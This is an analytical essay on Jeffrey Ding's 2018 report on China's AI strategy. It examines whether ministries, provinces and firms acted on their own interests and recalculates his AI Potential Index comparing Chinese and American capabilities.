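# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" and its reading of China's AI plan

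## China's 2017 AI plan and the report Ding wrote about it

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, is a report on China's strategy for artificial intelligence. Ding wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The Chinese government had issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) in July 2017, with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding argued that ministries, local governments, laboratories and companies were each pursuing their own interests, whereas many readers abroad saw the plan as the blueprint for a single campaign run from Beijing. He put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's.

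### Who issues plans, and what they bind

The State Council is China's central government cabinet. It stands above the ministries and issues the broadest plans. Four bodies below that level have done much of the work on AI:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MoST) runs national research programmes. The State Council gave it the daily work of carrying out the 2017 plan.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. It allocates investment funds and approves major projects, powers that have earned it the nickname "mini State Council".
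- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry. In December 2017 it followed the State Council with a three-year action plan of its own, which has benchmarks for products such as connected cars and service robots.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. It had only a marginal part in AI policy before 2020, as Singer and Sheehan recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), and then became the dominant regulator, with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

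Provincial governments hold the same rank as central ministries, according to *Appendix A*, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' guide to China's government structure, so a ministry cannot simply give a province orders. Provinces carry out central policy and also make much of their own. Provincial and local governments accounted for 59 per cent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 per cent in 2007–2011, according to a later essay Ding wrote for Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

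The 2017 plan was an instruction to all of these bodies. China's State Council (2017) addressed it to every provincial government, every ministry and every institution under its direct control, and told them to "please carefully implement" it. The phrase looks routine, since the State Council (2016) had used it the previous November for a five-year plan on emerging industries. The government called the document a "guideline" in an English summary for foreign readers, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017).

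The last chapter does include some means of enforcement. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by specialists in Chinese technology policy, a "leading small group" above the ministries coordinates the plan, an AI Plan Implementation Office inside MoST moves it forward, and annual and mid-term assessments track progress and allow for changes. But the State Council left lower bodies to break down the tasks, name the responsible units and write the schedules. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* describes this as the usual pattern for such documents, with the State Council giving a general direction and central departments and local governments working out the concrete measures.

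Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, called the plan more of a "wish list" than a plan. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), he counted 530 words of strategic objectives in the English text against 6,704 words of "focus tasks", ranging from maritime robots to parcel sorting and smart fisheries. In his account, nobody orders a given mayor to deliver any particular item, but mayors who want promotion have reason to deliver some of them, because the State Council's endorsement made AI a way to stand out in the Communist Party's evaluations of officials. The Party does not publish its criteria, so outsiders can only guess how much AI counted. The government still uses plans to signal its priorities. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, described the targets in the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 as aspirations that guide where officials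 and firms put their effort.

### The three stages and their targets

The State Council divided the plan into three stages and attached two figures to each.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over RMB 150 billion | over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over RMB 400 billion | over RMB 5 trillion |
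| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion | over RMB 10 trillion |

At the exchange rate Ding used, the 2030 targets come to about $151 billion and $1.5 trillion. To judge how ambitious the plan's figures were, he compared them with an estimate by the market research firm iiMedia, which put the output of China's AI industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and about 15 billion in 2017. Meeting the 2020 target would therefore take a tenfold rise in three years, with output more than doubling every year. Growth could then be much slower. The core industry would need to grow by about 22 per cent a year to get from the 2020 target to the 2025 one, and by about 20 per cent a year from there to 2030. The comparison with 2017 depends on iiMedia's estimate, and Ding warned that the State Council may have worked from a different starting figure.

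Ding reads the figures as gross output, which is everything an industry sells, both to final users and to other industries that use its products as inputs. If a chip maker sells a chip for 100 yuan to a camera maker, and the camera maker sells the finished camera for 300, their combined gross output is 400 yuan, although the final buyer paid only 300. Gross output is larger than an industry's contribution to GDP. The Chinese text uses only the term *chanye guimo*, literally "industry scale", and DigiChina's translators kept the word "scale". Ding argued that "gross output" was more precise than "scale" or "market size". The government's English summary uses "total output value" for the 2030 figure, which supports his reading.

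Ding called the line between core AI and AI-related industry "fuzzy" and found his best guide to it in the 2016 "Internet Plus" AI plan. That plan, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has nine project areas. The first, "core technology", covers deep learning, basic hardware and software such as chips and operating systems, and general techniques such as computer vision. Smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots come under separate headings. Ding concluded that core AI means the general-purpose technology that any industry can use, while AI-related industry means applications in particular industries.

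The 2016 text does not separate core AI from related industries so clearly. It lists chips and operating systems under core technology, but those for smart cars under vehicles. It lists shared training data and computing power separately from core technology, though any industry could use them. Because the related targets are roughly seven to twelve times the core ones, an official could meet a core target on paper by reclassifying a modest share of the car or robot industry as core. The 2016 planners wanted an AI market "at the 100-billion level" by 2018, but iiMedia put AI output at only about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the planners were either very optimistic or counting more than iiMedia did.

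### Earlier plans and the AlphaGo match

The NDRC, MoST, MIIT and CAC had issued the "Internet Plus" AI plan in May 2016. That November, the State Council published its 13th Five-Year Plan for strategic and emerging industries, which ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to its list of science megaprojects, which receive substantial funding. The State Council built the 2017 plan around that megaproject, which was the "1" in a scheme the drafters called "1 + N". The N stood for existing research programmes that were also to support AI.

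Many accounts trace AI's new urgency in China to a Go match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go comes from China, and two professors who advised on the 2017 plan described the match as a "Sputnik moment" for officials there. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on the Chinese search engine Baidu had their biggest spike of the year just after it. Ding treated the match as one turning point among several. He traced the state's support for frontier technologies back to a 2006 science plan. He also thought the Obama administration's AI reports of late 2016 might have served the drafters as a model, though he cautioned that Americans tend to see their own country reflected in what other governments do.

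### The top-down reading

The 2030 goal got most of the attention abroad. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and senior American officers spoke of a new space race. Much of this reaction rested on the view that China's AI development follows a coordinated strategy set in Beijing, which can be called the top-down reading. Some passages in the plan support this reading. The drafters praised the socialist system's power to concentrate forces on major undertakings under "basic principles", but in the next principle, "Market-Dominant", they left the choice of technical route to companies.

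The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, took the top-down view in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Its analysts wrote of "China's centrally-directed effort" and reported that most observers saw this "unified effort" as a unique advantage over the United States. The doubts they mentioned, including corruption and a tendency to overinvest, were about how well the effort worked. That spring, MERICS in Berlin wrote that "the top-down approach gained particular momentum" in AI, and pointed to the 18 provinces and municipalities that had drawn up AI plans by mid-April. Those plans could reflect either obedience to the central government or local ambition.

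Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, collected many more examples. In one, from 2018, Ives and Holzmann wrote that China's "current top-down approach" mobilised "massive amounts of capital and labor towards a specific target". Zeng also cited Ding's report among the works that describe a unified, whole-of-nation approach, perhaps because Ding had written of "whole-of-society measures", though elsewhere in the same article Zeng relied on Ding for the opposite point.

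Lorand Laskai's August 2017 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Beijing's AI Strategy*, is another piece that fits the top-down reading poorly, though it is often grouped with it. Its subtitle was "Old-School Central Planning with a Futuristic Twist", and Laskai wrote that China would rely on "old-school centrally guided economic development". But he also reported that provinces and companies had made AI a priority before the plan came out, and that MoST was using the plan to regain influence from rival ministries. Ding cited the post as evidence for his own view. The specialists who translated the plan also gave a mixed reading. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers called the plan a legacy of central planning. He later called it "a Santa's list" and said some passages were included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy.

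### Fragmented authoritarianism

Scholars of Chinese politics call this kind of bureaucracy "fragmented authoritarianism", a term Brødsgaard credits to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. In the opening chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), Lieberthal wrote that authority below the very top of the Chinese system is "fragmented and disjointed". A large project often needs the consent of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others, so they bargain. The reforms of the 1980s increased this fragmentation by letting local governments and agencies raise money outside the central budget and spend it on their own priorities.

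Lieberthal did not think the leadership was helpless, and he acknowledged that the model was based mostly on interviews with economic officials, with little access to the military or the security services. Its general picture still became widely accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* describes that system as "neither monolithic nor rigidly hierarchical".

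"The fragmented reading" is a label borrowed from this literature for the view that China's AI development results largely from ministries, local governments and firms acting in their own interests under broad signals from the central government. Ding himself framed his argument as a correction to the picture of a "top-down and monolithic" China.

### What Ding set out to do

Ding translated Chinese policy texts and books, compiled figures on China's AI capabilities from many sources, and spoke with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He also relied on other people's reporting, which he acknowledged. These sources differ from Lieberthal's interviews inside the ministries. They are good evidence of what each body announced and when, but weaker evidence of what officials said to one another. The report quickly received coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg and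 the *South China Morning Post*, according to GovAI, as the Oxford centre is now known.

It has four parts, and in each one Ding took on a belief that he called a myth.

| Part | Subject | The myth | Ding's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Earlier Chinese plans and other countries' strategies | The 2017 plan was the start of China's AI planning | It formalised work that local governments and companies had already begun, and borrowed from older science plans |
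| Components | How policy affects chips, data, research and the commercial sector | China's approach is top-down and monolithic | The centre guides, but agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursue their own interests |
| Capabilities | China's strength in AI compared with America's | China is winning the AI arms race | China has about half of America's capabilities, and may define "winning" differently |
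| Consequences | Safety and ethics, military use, the economy and social control | China has little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety | Substantive discussion has begun, for example in a book by the research institute of the internet company Tencent |

In his answer to the second myth, Ding says the central government plays "an important guiding role". He and the people he disagreed with both accepted that Beijing sets a direction, but they differed over how much of what followed was due to Beijing.

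## The argument that ministries, local governments and firms pursued their own interests

Ding's evidence is better for some actors than for others. He used policy documents for the ministries, a few examples for local governments, and investment and hiring decisions for the companies. He compared AI with biotechnology, which the Chinese state had promoted since the 1980s, to explain why so many organizations were involved. AI has uses in almost every industry, so more ministries and cities have a reason to take part than in biotechnology. Private companies were also already leading the AI field. The genomics company BGI, by contrast, raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what the internet company Alibaba had raised.

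### The ministries

"Deciphering China's AI Dream" describes infighting among ministries over AI policy. The "Internet Plus" AI plan of May 2016 assigned four agencies to advance the AI industry: MoST, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC. In the 2017 plan, the State Council put the implementation office under MoST and, by Ding's account, did not mention the other three, which he found notable in such a comprehensive text. He explained this with Laskai's argument that MoST wanted to regain influence from rivals, including other ministries and China's academies of science and engineering. MIIT issued its own action plan in December 2017. Fifteen bodies eventually joined MoST's office, and the announcement of its opening named both MoST and the NDRC, so Ding expected the infighting to continue.

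Ding's account obscures the order of events. He described MIIT's December plan and then wrote that the office opened "four months later". He was counting from July, but the phrase seems to mean April 2018, a month after his report came out. MoST launched the office on 15 November 2017, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from a trade association of American technology companies. MIIT published its plan a month later. The ministry wrote in the plan's first paragraph that its purpose was to implement the State Council's plan, and the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it the same way. This could be an ordinary division of labour, since the State Council normally leaves the details to ministries, but a ministry defending its territory would probably have stated the same purpose.

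The drafting history also weakens the idea that MoST shut the others out. At a briefing that the State Council Information Office (2017) held on 21 July, Li Meng, a vice-minister of MoST, said that his ministry had drafted the plan with the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A group of senior scientists had proposed a national AI research programme in July 2016. Several hundred experts, some from companies, then contributed, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, approved the result. Li had an interest in presenting a united front, but if the NDRC and the academy helped to write the plan, it is hard to see it as a move by MoST against them.

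The agencies' next actions are better evidence of competition. In October 2017, the NDRC announced an AI industry alliance of more than 200 companies. A month later, MoST announced an advisory committee of 27 members, five of them from industry, as recorded in CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. That autumn, both agencies also called for new chips designed to run neural networks. MoST wanted a chip with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40, delivered in 2021. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) judged the NDRC to be as influential as MoST, regardless of which agency the plan put in charge. MoST controlled most of the central government's research funding, but the NDRC could grant subsidies quickly and at its own discretion.

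Ding cited the 2006 science and technology plan as a precedent. Premier Wen Jiabao had MoST and the Chinese Academy of Sciences draft it together, and about 2,000 officials, researchers and business managers took part. As officials steered the draft towards large projects chosen by the state, scientists objected to the control this gave bureaucrats over research. In autumn 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists, some of them working abroad, criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. These published complaints are much more direct evidence of conflict than Ding had for AI. But they show a dispute between scientists and officials, while his claim about AI is mainly that ministries were fighting each other.

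In a 2019 book chapter, Ding wrote that MoST and MIIT in particular were fighting over who should guide AI, because each hoped for the political credit. He again cited Laskai, whose post does not mention MIIT. Zeng later made the same argument about the ministries, citing Ding and Laskai, so all three accounts depend heavily on one analyst's inference. MoST does seem to have benefited, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified it as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020.

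In 2018 Ding had cited competing interests mainly to correct a false picture of China, but in the 2019 chapter he treated them as an obstacle to China's goals. He blamed them for "data islands", separate stores of data that are hard to combine, which he considered a serious bottleneck for AI. He also doubted that the government's plans would achieve their aims. Since 2014 the state had invested only $12 billion of an announced $150 billion semiconductor fund, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in a single year. Earlier megaprojects had often moved money from good laboratories to institutions with better political connections.

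### Local governments

Ding's clearest example of a local government acting early is Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, which announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the State Council issued its plan. But officials in Tianjin could well have known by then that the plan was coming. Drafting had begun the previous year, hundreds of experts knew about it, and Premier Li Keqiang had included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time.

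Ding's broader example was recruitment. The central government ran "Thousand Talents" schemes to attract scientists from abroad, while headhunters working for city governments and technology companies made their own visits to foreign universities and firms. After reviewing these channels, Ding concluded that many players were pursuing their own interests while taking general cues from Beijing. The central schemes made 1,510 awards from 6,200 applications between 2009 and 2011, but several studies found that most of the best Chinese scientists abroad had stayed there. Zeng adds that cities such as Wuxi had recruited Chinese entrepreneurs from overseas first, and that the central government adopted the idea after other cities had copied it.

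Local governments also invested directly through government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that invest in chosen industries. By Ding's account, these funds had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese startups, shifting towards healthcare and AI in 2015 and 2016. The funds aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion in 2016, while private venture funds raised 2.2 trillion. This comparison overstates the guidance funds' relative size, because the first figure is a target and the second is money investors had actually provided. None of the 911 funds had yet sold a stake in a company at a profit, which Ding attributed partly to rules on where and in which industries they could invest. Such rules serve a city's interest in having companies within its borders rather than a national interest in backing the country's best companies.

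Once the national plan was out, cities competed openly. Shanghai published its own plan in November 2017 and signed an agreement with 15 AI organisations in December. In January 2018 Beijing announced an AI industrial park in its Mentougou district, though Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind it. They found that most local plans echoed the national priorities and promoted whatever the area was already good at. Ding similarly wrote in his 2019 chapter that the State Council's plan had prompted many local governments to publish plans and set up funds. This account credits the central government more than the Tianjin example does.

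### Companies

China's three largest internet companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, were investing in AI well before 2017. Ding described how they used overseas laboratories to hire foreign researchers. Baidu had two in Silicon Valley, Tencent had one in Seattle, and Alibaba planned seven as part of a $15 billion research programme. Baidu, the phone maker Huawei and a startup called Cambricon were also designing AI chips. The companies had commercial reasons for all of this, but it also suited the state. In its 2017 plan, the State Council encouraged AI companies to "go out" (in DigiChina's translation) and establish research centres abroad. Cambricon, which began as a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had state backing.

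At the November 2017 meeting that launched its office, MoST chose four companies to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging, and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, for voice technology. In *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*, Meng and Dai reported the choice as the naming of national champions. Ding also saw it as the government picking winners. He thought the endorsement might help Baidu work with carmakers and Tencent get hospital data, and might reduce competition in all four fields.

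Each company was already working in the field that MoST gave it. "None of these are new initiatives," Triolo and Goodrich wrote, adding that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. They described the big companies as showing deference to the plan while carrying on with their existing business. MoST may have chosen the fields based on what the companies were already doing, but its choice could still have changed who would succeed in them.

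The state did have ways to pressure companies. More than 35 technology companies, including Baidu, had set up Party committees to check that their operations served the Party's objectives. Regulators had also discussed taking 1 per cent stakes in the largest internet companies, which would have given officials board seats. Ding included both facts, and neither fits easily with the idea that companies were free to pursue their own interests.

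### "Strongly guide"

Despite these separate interests, Ding wrote at the end of the same chapter that the directives in the State Council's plan "strongly guide the actions of universities, research institutes, and the private sector". He called China's approach "whole-of-society" and contrasted it with that of other governments, which have less power over society and may change course after an election.

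These statements are compatible with the rest of his argument if "whole-of-society" means only that many bodies take part over a long period, each for its own reasons. "Strongly guide" is harder to fit, because it is a claim about how much the plan changed what others did. To support it, Ding would have needed an example of a company or university that, because of the plan, gave up something it wanted to do or took on something it didn't want to do. Most of his company examples show the opposite. He also cited MIIT's action plan as a sign of the government's strong guiding role, because the ministry had brought together 30 leading companies to develop the indicators. But those companies were also guiding the ministry, since they were helping to write their own targets.

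This is probably why Zeng could cite the report on both sides. He again listed it with the "whole-of-nation" accounts in a later article, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*.

### Zeng's count of provincial plans

Ding's evidence that local governments had moved first came down to a few examples. Zeng, a political scientist, tested the idea more systematically in his *Global Policy* article, using published policies and interviews in China. He compared the dates of provincial AI plans with those of the central ones, and then checked whether the provinces' targets fitted the national target. ("Provinces" here includes cities of the same rank, such as Shanghai.)

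He took the dates from a count by Yiou, a Chinese research company. Ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. In total, 14 provinces had issued 20 plans before the State Council published its own in July 2017. All 14 published more afterwards, but many of the new plans continued or modified the old ones. Zeng called this "old wine in a new bottle", because provinces presented existing programmes as their answer to the State Council in the hope of central support. Anyone who looked only at plans from 2017 onwards could therefore have concluded that the provinces were simply obeying Beijing.

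The targets also fail to match. These are the figures he collected for 2020, in billions of yuan:

| Province | Core AI industry | AI-related industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 | – |
| Beijing | 50 | 500 |
| Zhejiang | 50 | 500 |
| Guangdong | 50 | 300 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 300 |
| Anhui | 15 | 100 |
| Hunan | 10 | 100 |
| Liaoning | 6 | 40 |
| Jilin | 5 | 40 |
| Heilongjiang | 5 | – |
| Guangxi | 3 | 20 |
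| Fujian | – | 100 |
| **Total** | **344** | **2,000** |
| **National target** | **150** | **1,000** |

Shanghai and any one of the four provinces that promised 50 billion would together have met the national core target. A 2020 total should exclude Hunan and Zhejiang, whose deadlines were 2021 and 2022. Without them, the core total is RMB 284 billion, still almost twice the national target, and the related total is 1,400 billion. The actual industry was much smaller, with core AI at 57 billion in 2019 according to one estimate that Zeng cites. An AI expert he interviewed at a Chinese university saw no reason to worry about the numbers, because AI targets, unlike those for reducing poverty, had no pass mark and the results depended on what a province chose to count.

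These totals are strong evidence that nobody in Beijing had divided the national target among the provinces, but weaker evidence that the provinces were acting independently. Eleven of them set targets for "core AI industry", the State Council's own category, and nine of those eleven used its 2020 deadline. The national plan seems to have influenced the kind of target the provinces set, but not its size.

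### Who started, who coordinated and who benefited

Zeng concluded that China's AI policy had largely started in the provinces and then moved up to the central government. That follows only if the provinces acted without prompting, but Beijing had already prompted them several times. In May 2015 the State Council issued "Made in China 2025", an industrial strategy that promoted robotics and smart manufacturing, and in July it issued its general "Internet Plus" plan. Zeng's main example of an early local plan is Guangdong's scheme for intelligent manufacturing, which he dates to February 2016, nine months after "Made in China 2025" had made the subject a national priority. Laskai wrote that provinces and large cities had adopted their AI policies as part of the 13th Five-Year Plan, and gave Tianjin as an example. Ding's best local case may therefore have been a response to an earlier plan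 from Beijing.

Zeng answers that the earliest provincial plans date from 2009, and that many came before the central government's 2012 policy on the "internet of things", or networked everyday devices. But Triolo and Goodrich date the government's efforts on the internet of things to 2008, so even the 2009 plans may have had a central precedent. It is also unclear what made a 2009 plan an AI plan, given how vague Zeng himself found the term. The 2006 science plan is older still, as is a state research programme from the 1980s that paid for some of the technology behind AI. The centre and the provinces had been borrowing from each other for so long that it may be impossible to say which moved first.

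A province that started early could still have joined a well-run national campaign, so early starts alone don't show that coordination was weak. Zeng's evidence on coordination is more convincing. Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to attract the same scarce engineers and companies. At least eight local governments held AI conferences in 2018, and they competed for the same few technology executives as guests.

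But the central government can also steer through competition. It can announce a direction, let the provinces compete, and adopt whatever works. Zeng describes this method and quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who wrote that it puts the risks on local governments and gives the centre "welcome scapegoats" when an experiment fails. The promotion incentives that Matt Sheehan described for mayors would have a similar effect. If the leadership wanted many attempts at once, it was willing to accept overlapping targets. Zeng accepts part of this argument, but says Beijing held back because it mainly wanted economic growth and had learned under Mao that central planning did not produce it.

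The two readings are therefore closer than their labels suggest. A government that steers by competition can get more AI companies, parks and laboratories, but it has much less control over which ones it gets or how much money it wastes.

Provinces won support for programmes they already had, MoST gained an office, and four companies gained an official endorsement. Some businesses did well just by calling themselves AI companies. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that put the share of fake AI companies in China at "90% or even 99%", though that figure is hard to take literally. But financing for the industry fell by about a third in 2019, and 336 technology startups closed.

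Benefits like these do not show that the winners were acting independently. Governments use subsidies and endorsements to get others to do what they want, so a company that profited from the plan may simply have been following it. Cases in which local or private interests worked against the national goal are more useful evidence. For example, local rules kept the guidance funds from investing in better companies elsewhere. Companies that took subsidies for AI they did not have are a clearer case, because the state paid for technology it did not get.

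## The AI Potential Index and how its scores were calculated

In 2017, the press was full of talk about an AI arms race, and Ding wanted a number to test the claim that China was winning it. His AI Potential Index (AIPI) estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that the country completely controlled the technology.

### The method

The index has four "drivers" that Ding thought AI progress depends on: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. Nobody can measure a country's research or data directly, so for each driver he chose one to three proxy measures, which are countable figures that stand in for the thing itself. He expressed each figure as a percentage of the world total, averaged the percentages within each driver, and then averaged the four drivers.

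| Driver | Proxy measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Financing of FPGA makers, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | **Driver average** | **5.8** | **46.2** |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| | **Driver average** | **20.0** | **5.5** |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
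| | **Driver average** | **16.8** | **37.3** |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | **Driver average** | **25.9** | **41.1** |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and AAAI is one of the leading AI research conferences. The final step is a simple average:

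- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Before rounding, China's score is 53 per cent of America's. The two countries together have about half of the world's capabilities on this measure, and countries that Ding did not score have the rest. Hardware accounts for most of the gap between China and America. America leads by 40 points in hardware, about 20 in research and 15 in the commercial sector, while China leads by 14.5 in data.

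### Whether data could outweigh everything else

Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, argued that China was in the best position to benefit from AI because data was the ultimate driver. Ding used the index to work out how important data would have to be for that to hold. Suppose data has a weight of *w* and each of the other drivers has a weight of 1. The other three drivers add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries draw level when:

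20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives 14.5*w* = 76.1, so *w* is about 5.25. Data would need more than five times the weight of each other driver, or about 64 per cent of the index's total weight.

Ding's own answer was "over four times". In a footnote, he multiplied the data driver by a factor and divided the other three drivers by the same factor, which came out at 2.29. The relative weight of data is therefore 2.29 squared, or 5.25. He seems to have rounded 2.29 down to 2 before squaring it. His statement is true, but it makes Qi Lu's position look slightly easier to defend than it is.

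The answer also depends on how much data China has. CCID Consulting, a Chinese firm, projected that China would have 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030. If China's figure rose to 30 and nothing else changed, data would need only about three times the weight of each other driver. But Ding also suggested that data might matter less in future because developers could train some systems, such as robots, in simulations.

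### How far the score depends on the proxies

Ding's report contains enough figures to calculate the index in other ways. The first row of the table below is his result, and the rest are recalculations from his data.

| Version of the index | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 33 | 53% |
| Without the data driver | 16 | 42 | 39% |
| Without the hardware driver | 21 | 28 | 75% |
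| Semiconductor production as the only hardware measure | 17 | 33 | 50% |
| Share of the 500 fastest supercomputers added to hardware | 19 | 31 | 61% |
| Alternative estimate of investment in AI companies | 19 | 33 | 58% |

The last row uses an estimate by the investment database IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, which gave China 33.18 per cent of the world's AI funding and the United States 51.10 per cent. Ding mentioned this estimate in his text but used one from the Wuzhen Institute in the index. China scores below the United States in every version, so the ranking is fairly secure. The finding that China's score is about half the US score is less secure, since the ratio ranges from about two-fifths to three-quarters.

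The number of mobile phone users is the weakest proxy, and it has the most influence on the score. As the only measure of data, it makes up a quarter of the score, while each commercial measure makes up a twelfth. Ding chose it because he had projections of China's share of the world's data but not of America's. It counts phones inside a country, so it leaves out the data that American companies hold on users abroad. The two countries' percentages are also slightly inconsistent. China's 1.4 billion users at 20.0 per cent imply a world total of 7.0 billion, while America's 416.7 million at 5.5 per cent imply 7.6 billion. Using the same total for both countries would change either score by less than half a point.

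The FPGA figure also looks odd, in this case because it covers only two companies in each country. Ding himself wrote that graphics processors (GPUs) were the best chips for training AI. Four of America's ten leading chip makers specialised in them, and none of China's did. But removing the FPGA figure hardly changes the result, because America's share of semiconductor production is just as dominant.

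A more serious omission is the computing power available for training. A country's share of chip production measures what its factories make, but a Chinese laboratory could train its models on imported GPUs as long as foreign governments allowed the sale. Ding considered including supercomputers but left them out because their link to AI was speculative. China had nearly caught up with America on that measure by June 2017, when it had 159 of the world's 500 fastest systems and America had 168.

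Some of the figures were also changing quickly. China's share of presentations at AAAI rose from 12.1 per cent in 2010 to 21.9 per cent in 2014 before falling to the 20.5 per cent used in the index, and Ding warned that the missing years after 2015 could matter. China's share of global startup funding was much more volatile, rising from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. With the 2016 figure, China's overall score would have been 14.

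Taking any average of the drivers is also a problem, because it ignores how they depend on one another. A country with all of the world's data but no chips, researchers or AI companies would score 25, although it could do almost nothing with the data. Ding knew that the drivers were interdependent, and noted that GPUs improved the performance of algorithms while new algorithms made it possible to use larger amounts of hardware efficiently.

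Ding answered many of these objections in advance. He described the index as a "first-cut estimate" and said that the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact numbers. He could use only proxies with reliable data for both countries, and he accepted that some things, such as data quality or exceptional research talent, could not be counted. He gave the drivers equal weight as a starting point that others could adjust, because a survey of AI experts had found no agreement on which mattered most. These are good answers to the objection that the proxies reverse the ranking, but they are a weaker defence of "about half", which is a claim about relative size and one of his main findings.

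### What the score says about who directs AI

The index measures national totals, so it can help assess whether China is winning, but not whether its AI development is top-down or fragmented. A campaign directed from Beijing and uncoordinated efforts by cities and companies could both produce a score of 17.

Most of the index's figures are from 2015 to 2017, and the State Council issued its plan only in July 2017. The plan had little time to affect them, so a low score is better understood as a starting point for later comparisons than as evidence that the plan failed or that competing interests held China back. Even if China's score had doubled by 2025, researchers would still have needed other evidence to tell whether ministries, local governments or companies were responsible.

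### "Half as good"

The press soon treated a share of the world's capabilities as a measure of quality. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) reported that China's development of AI was "only half as good" as America's. But most of the proxies count people, companies, papers and money, so a country with half as many researchers would score half as much on that measure even if each of them were just as good. Axios also wrote that the United States led on every metric except data. Ding had said this about the four drivers, but China was ahead on one of the individual measures, startup funding in 2017. The figure seems to have had less influence in policy documents than in the press.

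Ding presented the comparison differently in his 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the testimony, which CSET published as *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, he divided national AI capabilities into three cross-sections: scientific inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry from basic technology to applications, and the branches of AI, such as computer vision and language processing. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States in AI technology. This was consistent with the AIPI, but the cross-sections could also show a country leading in one branch of AI while depending on other countries for its chips, a detail that a single score leaves out.

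In an interview that summer, Ding also said that there was no standard way to count AI specialists, and that some Chinese workers who claimed AI expertise might have only technical certificates (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). The number of AI experts had made up half of the research driver in his 2018 index. If the Chinese count was inflated in this way, the index scored China too high.

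### Later indices

Other organisations have since built larger indices. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, with default weights that users can change. The accompanying 2024 paper of the same name gave the United States 70.06 and China 40.17 for 2023. In the next edition, which used data up to 2024, the scores were 78.6 and 36.95, according to the news site LatestLY.

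China again has about half of America's score, but the agreement with Ding may be a coincidence. According to the 2024 paper, America overtook China in 2018, so China was ahead in 2017, when Ding was collecting his figures. Stanford's indicators include patents, where China is strong and which Ding left out of his index. The choice of indicators can apparently change which country comes first, a bigger effect than any of the recalculations above had.

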